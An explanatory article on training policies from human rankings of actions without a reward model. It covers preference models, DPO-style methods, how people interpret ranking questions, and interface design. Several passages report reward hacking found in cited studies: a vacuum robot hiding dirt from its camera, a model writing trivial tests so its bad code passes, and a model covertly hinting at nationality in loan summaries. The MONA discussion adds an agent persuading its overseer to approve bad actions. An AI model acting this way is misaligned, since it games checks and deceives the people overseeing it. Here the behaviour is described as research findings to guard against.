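# Training a policy from human rankings of actions, without a reward model

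## What it means to learn from ranked actions without a reward model

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent from relative judgements ("this is better than that") instead of numerical rewards. In the branch that uses ranked actions, a person orders the actions open to the agent in one situation, and a training procedure adjusts the agent's behaviour to agree with that order. Suppose a delivery robot in an office building finds a cleaning trolley parked across a doorway. It can wait, take a longer route by the lift, ask a passer-by to move the trolley, or push the trolley aside. A supervisor who knows the building ranks asking first, then the lift, then waiting, then pushing. This list is an *action ranking*, an order from best to worst over some or all of the actions available in one situation. The smallest ranking is an *action comparison*, a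 single judgement that one action is better than another. The supervisor's ranking of four actions contains six comparisons.

The conventional alternative is a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to every step the robot takes. The robot then learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. Choosing the numbers is difficult. An agent may collect the reward without doing the job, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) illustrate in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* with a vacuum robot that covers up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. Other numbers are arbitrary. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a medical study that set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The supervisor can rank the four actions without deciding how many minutes of delay equal one dented trolley.

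### The basic terms

A *state* is whatever in the situation may bear on the choice: the robot's position, the trolley, the parcel's destination. An *action* is one of the things the robot can do there. A *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule, often a neural network, that gives each action *a* a probability in each state *s*; before training, the robot's policy might give each of the four actions a probability of one quarter. Acting for a while produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. The *return* of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as a sum with one term for each step:

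$$R(\tau)=r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\,r(s_{H-1},a_{H-1}).$$

Here $r(s_0,a_0)$ is the reward for taking the first action, $a_0$, in the starting state, $s_0$, and the later terms follow the same pattern. The trajectory has *H* steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on the future.

Suppose the building does have a reward of −1 for each minute until delivery and −30 for any damage, with no discount (γ = 1). The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π from then on. If asking leads to delivery in three minutes on average, its action value is −3. The lift takes five minutes (−5) and waiting takes nine (−9). Pushing takes two minutes but breaks something half the time, so its value is −17. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of what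 the policy would do in that state. If the policy chooses each of the four actions with equal probability, the average is −8.5, so the advantages are +5.5 for asking, +3.5 for the lift, −0.5 for waiting and −8.5 for pushing. Ranking by advantage gives the same order as ranking by value, because the same average is subtracted from every action's value.

### Why an order can be enough

To act well at the doorway, the robot has to take the action with the highest value, and how much higher that value is makes no difference. Asking beats the lift by two minutes here, but the robot should still ask if the margin were two hours. Fürnkranz and colleagues argue on this basis against learning a numerical value for every action. They also argue against recording only the best action. A ranking includes the fallback (the lift, if nobody is passing), and it gives an agent that is still exploring some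 indication of which alternatives are worth trying.

Wirth and colleagues point out that picking the top-ranked action in every state yields the best long-term outcome if the person ranks actions by their long-term consequences. Rankings of immediate appeal don't guarantee this, because they provide no way to weigh a small sacrifice in one state against a gain in another.

A policy generalises from a limited number of examples, so it will be wrong somewhere, and it should be wrong where mistakes do the least harm. Even far-sighted rankings don't contain the information needed for this. One ranking of the actions at the doorway and another of the actions at the top of a staircase don't show in which of the two places a mistake would be worse.

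### Two routes from the same rankings

A developer with a few thousand rankings can use them in two ways. The more common way is to fit a *reward model*, a separate function that predicts a numerical reward, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning against its predictions. For the robot, this means training a network to score actions so that its scores agree with the supervisor's rankings, then letting the robot practise thousands of deliveries, in simulation or in the building, while the network supplies the reward. The other way is to use the rankings to directly train the policy, or a ranker that immediately yields one. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, makes the same distinction between "reward-based" and "reward-free" methods.

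Training a reward model first has advantages. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that developers can evaluate the reward model in isolation, and that the agent can keep learning from experience that no person has labelled. But Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four separately trained networks in a typical system, and errors in the reward function pass into the estimates of action value and then into the policy. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, also describe reward models as prone to overfitting when there are few comparisons. Direct training has drawbacks too. *SP3O* (2026) argues that well-known direct methods work only under restrictive assumptions. One of these, discussed below, is that the agent makes a single decision.

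### From noisy rankings to scores

People are not perfectly consistent. The supervisor might put the lift above asking on another day, and a colleague might disagree with both lists. Most methods on either route therefore treat judgements as noisy evidence of hidden scores, and the standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a\succ b\mid s)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\exp f(s,b)}=\sigma\big(f(s,a)-f(s,b)\big).$$

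The left-hand side is the probability that a person places action *a* above action *b* in state *s*. The function *f*(*s*, *a*) is the score of action *a* in that state, exp is the exponential function, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. If the four actions have scores of 2 (asking), 1 (lift), 0 (waiting) and −2 (pushing), the model predicts that people will place asking above the lift 73 per cent of the time and above pushing 98 per cent of the time.

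The Plackett–Luce model extends this to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best action from the full set, remove it, pick the best of the rest, and continue until none remain. Write $a_{(1)}$ for the action in first place, $a_{(2)}$ for the one in second place, and so on down to $a_{(K)}$, where *K* is the number of actions in the ranking. Then

$$P\big(a_{(1)}\succ a_{(2)}\succ\dots\succ a_{(K)}\mid s\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp f(s,a_{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp f(s,a_{(j)})}.$$

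Each factor is the probability of choosing the action in place *k* from those not yet placed. The denominator is the sum of the exponentiated scores of those remaining actions. For the supervisor's ranking, the factors are 0.66, 0.71, 0.88 and 1, and their product, about 0.41, is the model's probability for the whole ranking. If people ranked at random, that probability would be 1 in 24. With two actions, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

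Predicted rankings depend only on the differences between scores in the same state. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends on the state alone leaves every predicted ranking unchanged. Rankings collected at the doorway and at the lift therefore can't alone put scores from the two places on a common scale. The fitted gap between two actions' scores reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better that action is. If every supervisor always chose asking over the lift, the best-fitting gap would grow without limit, even though asking is better by two minutes.

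### Three degrees of "reward-free"

Methods that learn from ranked actions without a reward model fit quite different things in its place, and some of those things are close to a reward.

In the strictest case, the system represents only comparisons. Fürnkranz and colleagues train a separate classifier for each pair of actions, six in the robot's case, to predict from the state which of the two is better. To choose an action, the robot counts each prediction as a vote. If the classifiers match the supervisor, asking gets three votes, the lift two, waiting one and pushing none. The vote count ranks the actions, but no part of the system estimates how good an action is. The predictions can even form a cycle, with asking above the lift, the lift above waiting and waiting above asking, which no assignment of scores could reproduce. In their algorithm, the comparisons come from a program rather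 than a person. The program runs roll-outs, which are simulated continuations from a state, for both actions and checks which turned out better.

A weaker sense of the term allows a score, provided that it exists only inside the policy or ranker. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models, is the best-known example. They begin with the objective that the reward-model route normally uses: a high reward, less a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before preference training. The best policy π for any reward *r* under that objective satisfies

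$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*s*) depends only on the state. Because Bradley–Terry uses only differences within a state, the *Z* term cancels. What remains serves as the score of an action: how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference did. If the robot's reference policy gave asking and the lift one quarter each, and the trained policy gives them one half and one quarter, then with β = 1 the policy implies that people prefer asking two times out of three. Training, in outline, shifts the probabilities until such implied preferences fit the collected ones. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is candid about where the reward went.

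*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) makes a similar substitution for advantage, which it holds that human preferences track better than reward. In a version of reinforcement learning that also favours varied behaviour, the logarithm of the probability the policy gives an action can stand in for that action's advantage. Supervised learning on the preferences can therefore train the policy without a separate network for reward or advantage.

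The loosest sense admits a *critic*, a learned function that estimates action values, and leaves out only the reward network. Hejna and Sadigh fit such a function to people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. Their method rests on a rearrangement of the standard equation for action values:

$$r(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Here *s*′ is the next state, $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the expected return from there under the policy, and 𝔼 averages over the possible next states. If taking the lift is worth −5 and a minute later the robot stands in a corridor worth −4, the reward for that minute must have been −1. For a fixed policy, the rewards determine the action values and the action values determine the rewards, so the two contain the same information. Hejna and Sadigh avoid training and tuning a separate reward network, but anyone with the critic could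 compute a reward from it, and a mistaken critic implies a mistaken reward. Yang and colleagues take a similar approach. They learn general features of the environment from unlabelled experience, then use preferences to search for a vector of a few hundred numbers that specifies the task and therefore the action values. They train no reward model, but their derivation assumes a reward that is linear in the learned features.

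"Reward-free" can also describe the data. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026), it means that the learner never observes a numerical reward, though a hidden reward may still generate the preference labels in the experiments. Much of the field relies on such *simulated labellers*, programs that answer comparison questions from a known reward. Experiments with them can show that a learner manages without seeing rewards, but not that people would answer as consistently as the program. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term differently. Its agent gathers experience without any task signal and computes policies later, once someone supplies reward functions.

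### Ranking actions and ranking trajectories

Several of the methods above learn from comparisons of behaviour over time, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe pairs of trajectory segments as the most common kind of comparison. The supervisor would then watch two recorded deliveries and pick the better one. This is easier for the supervisor, who sees the outcome instead of having to predict it, but harder for the learner. If the robot asked politely at the doorway and later left the parcel on the wrong floor, the supervisor will prefer the other recording, and the training procedure has to attribute that preference to the wrong floor rather than the doorway, a problem called *temporal credit assignment*. Wirth and colleagues add that a trajectory comparison may reflect the starting points more than the behaviour, and in 2017 they knew of no algorithm that could handle trajectories with different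 initial states. An action ranking avoids both difficulties by holding the state fixed, but it requires many more judgements. Dong and colleagues contrast a data set that has one label for every step with one that has a single label for a pair of complete trajectories.

Chess annotation shows how much the two kinds of judgement can differ. Commentators rate individual moves from "blunder" to "excellent", and separately mark which side stands better in a position. Fürnkranz and colleagues interpret the position marks as evaluations of the whole sequence of moves so far. If only one move averts immediate defeat, that move is excellent, even if the position after it is still bad.

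Formally, an action comparison is a comparison of one-step trajectories, and Wirth and colleagues use this to treat action and trajectory comparisons in one framework. This can mislead when the scores in the Bradley–Terry model are returns, because the return of a one-step trajectory is just the immediate reward. At the doorway, asking, waiting and heading for the lift all receive the same reward of −1 for the first minute. A supervisor who ranks asking above waiting is looking beyond that minute, so the score behind an action ranking has to be an action value or an advantage.

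The distinction between ranking actions and ranking trajectories disappears when there is only one decision to make. A language model that answers a prompt makes one decision if the prompt counts as the state and the whole answer as the action, a set-up known as a *contextual bandit*. Ranking four answers to a prompt then means ranking four actions. DPO in its original form uses this set-up. *From r to Q* (2024) describes the same answer in smaller steps, where the state is the text so far and each action adds one token (a word or piece of a word). Under that description, two answers to a prompt are two trajectories from a common start. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that even systems that compute with single tokens usually take their reward from the whole response. Once a model runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, it makes a series of decisions,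 as a robot does, and a person who compares two of its finished sessions is ranking trajectories.

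## Asking people to rank actions

The question "Which of these actions is better?" doesn't specify what happens afterwards, so the person answering has to decide how to account for it. The supervisor at the doorway might compare only the immediate results of each action, or might assume that the robot will then continue as it usually does, mistakes included, or that it will then act as well as possible. These interpretations can produce different rankings of the same actions, and a training procedure designed for one interpretation will incorrectly use answers based on another.

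### Three readings of "better"

The table shows three actions, A, B and C, in one state. Each gives an immediate reward and leads to a different state. From there, the best possible behaviour might earn more than the agent's current policy would.

| Action | Immediate reward | Current policy then earns | Total | Best continuation then earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
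| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

By immediate reward, the order from best to worst is A, B, C. If the current policy continues, the order is B, A, C. With the best continuation, it is C, B, A. Three people who agree about every number in the table could therefore each give a different correct ranking.

The immediate reading ranks actions by *r*(*s*, *a*). The other two rank them by action values that differ only in the last term:

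$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],\qquad Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{*}(s')\big].$$

The first formula is the action value under the current policy. In the second, $V^{*}(s')$ is the expected return from the next state under an optimal policy, one that does as well as possible from every state.

Round-by-round training, in which the agent improves a little, gathers fresh rankings and improves again, needs the current-policy reading. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that an agent does at least as well as before if it switches in every state to the action with the highest value under its old policy. In the table, the agent switches to B and earns 4. Later rounds may also improve its behaviour in the place C leads to, until it earns 6 there. C should then rank first, so the person has to rank the actions again as the policy changes.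 The roll-outs of Fürnkranz and colleagues apply this reading automatically because they continue with the current policy.

When a policy is trained once on a fixed set of rankings, people need to rank each action as if the best possible actions will follow it, because an optimal policy takes an action with the highest $Q^{*}$ in every state. *Contrastive Preference Learning* relies on this when it proves that its method recovers the optimal policy, since the proof assumes an unlimited supply of preferences that follow the optimal advantage, $Q^{*}(s,a)-V^{*}(s)$. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, a program produced such preferences from the action values of an agent that already succeeded every time, whereas a person would have to rank actions without access to such an agent.

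A mismatch can leave the agent with a low reward. Suppose people answer with the best continuation in mind, and the agent learns to take C but not what to do next. It then gets 1, less than either of the other actions would have given. If people answer with the current policy in mind and training stops after one round, the agent settles for B and never gets the 6. If people consider only the immediate reward, the agent learns to take A. Ranking by immediate reward is safe only when the action doesn't affect what comes later, as when a language model gives a single answer and the exchange ends.

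### What people judge by

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested which quantity best predicts people's choices. Most earlier work had assumed that a person who compares two short clips of behaviour prefers the one with the larger sum of rewards, which the researchers call its *partial return*. They proposed *regret* instead, the amount by which the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones:

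$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_{t}\big[V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

For a single action, regret is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so ranking actions from lowest to highest regret is the same as ranking them by their best continuation. The regrets of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, so C ranks first, then B, then A.

The participants, recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. The researchers expressed the rewards in dollars: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, −1 or −2 for each move depending on the road surface, and small amounts for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

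The researchers scored each theory by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's actual answer. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. Regret fits better, but both theories leave most of the variation in individual answers unexplained. A separate test also favoured regret: among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

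This evidence is about clips, not alternative actions in one state, and it comes from people who had just learned the exact rewards. The researchers also chose a map on which bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find, so participants can't have been calculating regret precisely. They probably had a rough sense of whether the van was making progress.

The readings differ because a clip stops before all the consequences have occurred. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that regret and summed reward give the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. An action ranking covers only one step, so the person has to imagine nearly all the consequences that matter.

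People who rank actions may be wrong about what those actions lead to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure quickly. One person prefers a move to the left, believing that the grid wraps around and that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. Another person has the same goal but knows that the left edge is a dead end, and so prefers the opposite move. A learner that has the true map, and interprets the first person's preference as based on that map, will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

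Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the rewards in the clip plus the person's own estimate of the rewards that will follow. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how people form preferences, fitting both the rewards and the estimate recovers the person's goals even when their beliefs are mistaken. This method learns a reward function, which direct training does not. A policy trained directly on the rankings reflects both the goals and the beliefs behind them, so the robot goes left. It is therefore more important in direct training that the people ranking the actions understand the environment.

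### Changing the question

Rewording the question is the easiest way to get people to interpret it as training requires, but there is little evidence that it works. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three wordings on the delivery task, each with a group of nine people. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other two answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording about immediate outcomes caused a small but statistically significant shift towards summed reward. The wording about decision-making had no significant effect, though people in the control groups already leaned towards regret, which left less room for a shift.

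In a variant with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, ten people answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped this would draw attention to where the van ended up, but the answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

Teaching people a rule worked better. The researchers taught ten people to calculate summed reward and ten others to calculate regret, and let them practise with feedback. Both groups followed their assigned rule much more closely than a control group did. When the researchers repeated the lessons with new participants and then switched to an unfamiliar game about a spaceship, only the summed-reward lesson carried over. They suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Following a rule more closely didn't always help the algorithm. In the original game, it learned worse reward functions from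 the data of people taught to judge by summed reward than from the control group's data.

None of these questions had people judge an action by what would happen if the agent then carried on as it does now, which is the judgment that round-by-round training needs. To make that judgment, a person has to know how the agent behaves. A developer could play a few recordings of the agent's usual driving before each session and then ask, "Which action should the robot take here, given that it will then drive as it did in these recordings?" This could change the ranking at the doorway, where the lift should stay above waiting only if the robot reliably gets out on the right floor.

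### Judging before the outcome

A developer could run each action to its conclusion and have people rank the results instead of asking them to imagine the consequences. This removes some guesswork, but it lets luck affect the rankings. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize falls to 9, the average drops to −0.5 and the safe action is better. A person who judges by results ranks a win above the safe action and a loss below it in both cases, so their rankings can't show whether the gamble is worthwhile. A person who judges the decision itself prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9.

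Outcomes can also mislead when the agent has interfered with them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method around this concern. They name Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for *approval-directed agents* as a forerunner. Such an agent takes the action it expects an overseer would rate most highly after long consideration, even if it expects another action to produce a result the overseer would like more. The agent then relies on the overseer's foresight about what counts as a good plan.

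MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns this approval into a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA gives an action credit only for

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the instantaneous reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the instantaneous part mostly evaluates outcomes and is often zero while the agent is still working through intermediate plans. The approval part has to guide those steps. Since approval is a number that reinforcement learning maximises, MONA is not a reward-free method. Its experiments are relevant here because they compare judgement by foresight with judgement by outcome.

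Programs and language models, not people, gave all the feedback in these experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that was graded on those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. Under MONA, with the same feedback at each step, its measured score was lower but its code did better on a hidden set of proper tests. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but MONA didn't.

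The researchers then changed how they calculated approval for the loan summaries. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the summary's approval. The hidden hints came back after this change. Roll-outs rank actions in much the same way, so they carry a similar risk. They will usually rank actions more accurately than a person can if the measure of success is sound, as in a board game, but if the agent can corrupt the measure, the rankings will be corrupted too.

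As in MONA, a later success doesn't reinforce the steps that led to it when a method fits the policy in each state directly to people's rankings of actions in that state. An agent trained on rankings that reflect people's foresight therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick that they never ranked highly. This is an inference from the structure of the two methods, because Farquhar and colleagues tested approval scores, not rankings.

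### When the person can't see far enough

When people rank actions by foresight, the agent can learn only plans whose merits they recognise. A person who overlooks the 6 that follows C in the table will put C last, and an agent that learns from this person will never take C. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers concede that such moves would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with their method. In early 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time, which they thought could do only limited harm, and presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

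The approval doesn't have to be perfect. In a small grid world, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to an ideal approval signal, again computed by a program. The noise reduced performance when the agent looked only one step ahead. But even with a lot of noise, they found an intermediate planning horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

People can also put more effort into each judgement. Farquhar and colleagues suggest tournaments, prediction markets and even whole research projects, since training can wait for an answer when a deployed agent can't. They also suggest letting the agent explain its proposal first, but the agent could then talk the person into approving a bad action. MONA doesn't prevent this form of cheating, because it takes only one step. Other researchers, whose work they discuss, recommend using hindsight instead of foresight to counter flattery.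 They show the judge a simulated outcome, so that the judge can see whether a pleasing answer is also useful. The choice between foresight and hindsight depends on whether people's poor predictions or the agent's influence on the measured outcome is the greater danger in the task.

A person who knows more than the agent can also mislead it. For example, a footbridge on the robot's route might be unsafe one day in a hundred, and the supervisor might be able to tell which day when the robot's sensors can't. Accurate rankings will put the bridge above the detour on the other 99 days, so a robot that follows the majority of rankings will cross every day and eventually fall. Christiano described a similar problem for agents that learn only which action is best. A ranking can't convey that a fall is far worse than a detour, as a rating could, so the supervisor should rank actions based on what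 the robot can observe.

### Forms of answer

Picking the best of four actions gives three comparisons, because the winner beats each of the others. Ranking all four gives six, and choosing between two actions gives one. The Plackett–Luce model handles all of these answers. Its product stops after the first factor if the person picks only the best action, and after the second if the person ranks the best two.

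It often makes sense to stop before ranking every action, because a supervisor may know which action is best but have no opinion about which of two bad ones is worse. If the form requires a complete ranking, the supervisor will have to guess, and training will treat the guess like any other comparison. Corrections also provide comparisons, since a person who overrides the agent implicitly ranks the replacement above the original action.

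Ties need care because people can mean two different things by them. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish *indifference*, when each option is at least as good as the other, from *incomparability*, when neither is. Incomparability can arise when an agent has several goals and each option is better for a different one. If waiting is as good as taking the lift, and taking the lift is better than pushing the trolley, then waiting is also better than pushing. But if waiting and taking the lift are incomparable, perhaps because one is quieter and the other faster, we can't infer how waiting compares with pushing.

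Knox and colleagues gave participants separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell". They entered "same" as half a vote for each side, so that the loss for a pair is

$$-\tfrac12\log P(a\succ b\mid s)-\tfrac12\log P(b\succ a\mid s),$$

which is smallest when the model gives each side a probability of one half. They excluded the "can't tell" answers. Entering those as ties would have pushed the two scores together on the strength of no opinion at all. Leaving them out has a cost as well, because the difficult cases disappear from the data. A developer who keeps a list of them at least knows where to look for a better-informed judge.

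With graded marks, a person assesses one action at a time on an ordered scale. Chess annotators use six: "??" for a blunder, "?" for a bad move, "?!" for a dubious one, "!?" for an interesting one, "!" for a good one and "!!" for an excellent one. In a game that Fürnkranz and colleagues reproduce, Black moves the queen to g6 on move 13, and the annotator marks the move "?". The notes also consider advancing a pawn to a5, marked "?!", and capturing on c2 with the knight, marked "??". Since all three marks concern the same position, they give a ranking, with the pawn move best, then the queen move, then the knight capture. They don't show whether some other move would have been better still. If two moves had both received "?", they wouldn't necessarily be equally good, but their order would be unknown.

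The separate marks for positions run from a decisive advantage for White, through equal chances, to a decisive advantage for Black, with an extra symbol for "unclear". They should not be read as marks on the last move. A mark on a position resembles a state value, while a mark on a move compares it with the alternatives and so resembles an advantage in the reinforcement learning sense. Black was already in difficulty before move 13, and even after the pawn move, the best of the three, the annotator's line ends with White ahead. A learner that treated this as a rating of the pawn move would penalize it for earlier errors. A learner could also reward a bad move, because a player who overlooks an immediate checkmate may still have a very good position.

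Position marks can rank moves only when the positions result from alternative moves at the same point. The positions then have the same earlier history, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The knight capture leads to a clearly lost position for Black, which is worse than the position after the pawn move, so the position marks put these two moves in the same order as the move marks.

### Choosing which actions to show

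The robot at the doorway has four options, and the supervisor can rank them all. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so the developer has to choose a few. The developer could sample them from the current policy, which keeps the comparisons relevant to what the agent would do. But if the sample omits the best action, people can't rank it first. If the list at the doorway left out asking the passer-by, the supervisor would put the lift first and the robot would learn to take it. Adding a candidate from an older policy, one suggested by an expert, or the option to do nothing makes such omissions less likely.

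Candidates also need to cover the range from bad to good. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that is learning to walk and mostly falls over. If people only confirm that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as one that ranks crawling forward above lying still.

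Kompatscher and colleagues tested whether comparing varied behaviours helps in six simulated control tasks. A program simulated the user and chose comparisons spread evenly from the worst behaviours to the best. The resulting policies scored 0.92 on a normalised scale, against 0.58 with the same number of preferences when an algorithm chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). It probably also overstates the method's advantage, because the program could see the true returns when choosing what to compare, and a person can't.

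Knox and colleagues had a similar experience with human answers. Under the summed-reward theory, learning from their first batch of pairs produced a policy that did worse than acting at random. They collected a second batch, chosen by a different method, only because of this result. The regret theory did better with the first batch. A poor selection of pairs can therefore make a method look bad even when the people answering made no mistakes.

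Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to rank because no list can contain them all. A developer can show a few angles, each with a drawing of the path the robot would follow. If the person ranks 10 degrees above both 0 and 20, and quality has a single peak, the best angle must lie between 0 and 20. The next question can use a narrower range. Eventually the paths look identical and the person can only answer "same", which limits precision in practice.

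Many robots send new commands to their motors several times a second, and nobody can rank movements that small, so the developer has to decide how much behaviour counts as one action. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose actions could be individual joint movements or whole operations such as picking up an object. It describes matching feedback to the right level as a challenge in itself. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the delivery robot, "take the lift" is a reasonable unit. "Deliver the parcel" is too large, since it brings back the problem of working out which part of a long sequence deserved the credit. The experiments in *Contrastive Preference Learning* compared segments of 64 steps rather than single motor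 commands.

### Presentation and interfaces

Metz and colleagues treat each answer as a measurement that depends on the state of the person, the interface and the agent. The person's state includes what they know and how tired they are. In earlier studies reviewed by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, annotators often changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

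Some people will favour whichever option appears first. If the agent's own choice is always listed first, this habit biases the rankings toward the current policy. Shuffling the options turns that bias into noise, which more answers can average out. Repeating a few questions with the options in a new order shows how common the habit is. Knox and colleagues put their pairs in a random order, which also keeps fatigue late in a session from affecting only one kind of question.

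Numbers on the screen strongly influence people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed 39 people the summed reward of each clip and 43 others the regret, without telling them to use it. Both groups' answers moved significantly towards the displayed quantity, compared with 42 people who saw only the clips. If an interface displays the agent's own estimate beside each action, people could therefore repeat that estimate in their rankings, which would then be mistaken for independent judgement. Kompatscher and colleagues hide their system's predicted rewards from users for this reason.

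The most thoroughly tested alternative to showing one pair at a time is an interface that arranges recorded behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches the clips, moves any that don't belong, and marks one group as better. The system uses grey lines to suggest comparisons it is uncertain about and coloured lines to show those already made. If the groups contain *m* and *n* behaviours, the system turns the answer into max(*m*, *n*) pairs, enough for each behaviour to appear at least once. Its developers first tried using all *m* × *n* pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

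Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning used both this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop, for 21 minutes each. They produced 86.7 per cent more preferences with groups than with pairs. According to the task's true reward, 10.8 per cent of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent of those from pairs. The 86.7 per cent increase overstates how much judging effort groups save, because one decision about two groups of eight yields eight preferences. The trained robots scored 1,043 on average with groups and 648 with pairs, but with ten people the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more useful and more tiring, and one of the most successful called the pairwise version "less cognitively demanding".

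The study compared recordings of behaviour and used the answers to train a reward model, so it doesn't show how well people would rank groups of actions in a single state. The idea applies most naturally to continuous actions. Dozens of steering angles might fall into three clusters: passing the trolley on the left, passing it on the right and stopping short. A supervisor could rank the clusters and then compare individual angles within the best one. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 behaviours per round and users with some training, because a careless judgement about a group adds several wrong preferences to the data at once.

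## Training a ranker and taking its top action

The oldest way to turn an expert's choices into a policy is to train a program to predict which of two actions the expert would prefer, then have the agent take the action that wins its comparisons. Tesauro applied this procedure to backgammon in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1988). A backgammon player has about 20 legal moves after rolling the two dice.

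### Comparison training in backgammon

Tesauro had earlier trained neural networks to score one move at a time, which required a score for every move in the training data. Scoring every legal move by hand takes a long time, and the obviously bad moves need scores too, because a network trained without bad moves will rate everything highly. Experts also don't usually think in absolute scores. Recording which move they choose is easier. Choosing one of 20 moves gives 19 comparisons, each ranking the chosen move above a rejected one, but it doesn't show how the rejected moves rank against each other.

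Tesauro, who served as the expert, played both sides of 400 games and recorded only his preferred move in each position. The network took two board positions as input, one produced by the chosen move and one by an alternative, and learned to output 1 if the first input was better and 0 if the second was.

An ordinary network trained to compare two positions could rank *a* above *b* when *a* is on the left, but *b* above *a* when they are swapped. Its rankings could also form a cycle, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. Tesauro prevented both faults by building the network from two halves with the same weights. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output unit subtracts one number from the other. Swapping the positions therefore exactly reverses the answer, and cycles are impossible because the positions are ordered by their numbers.

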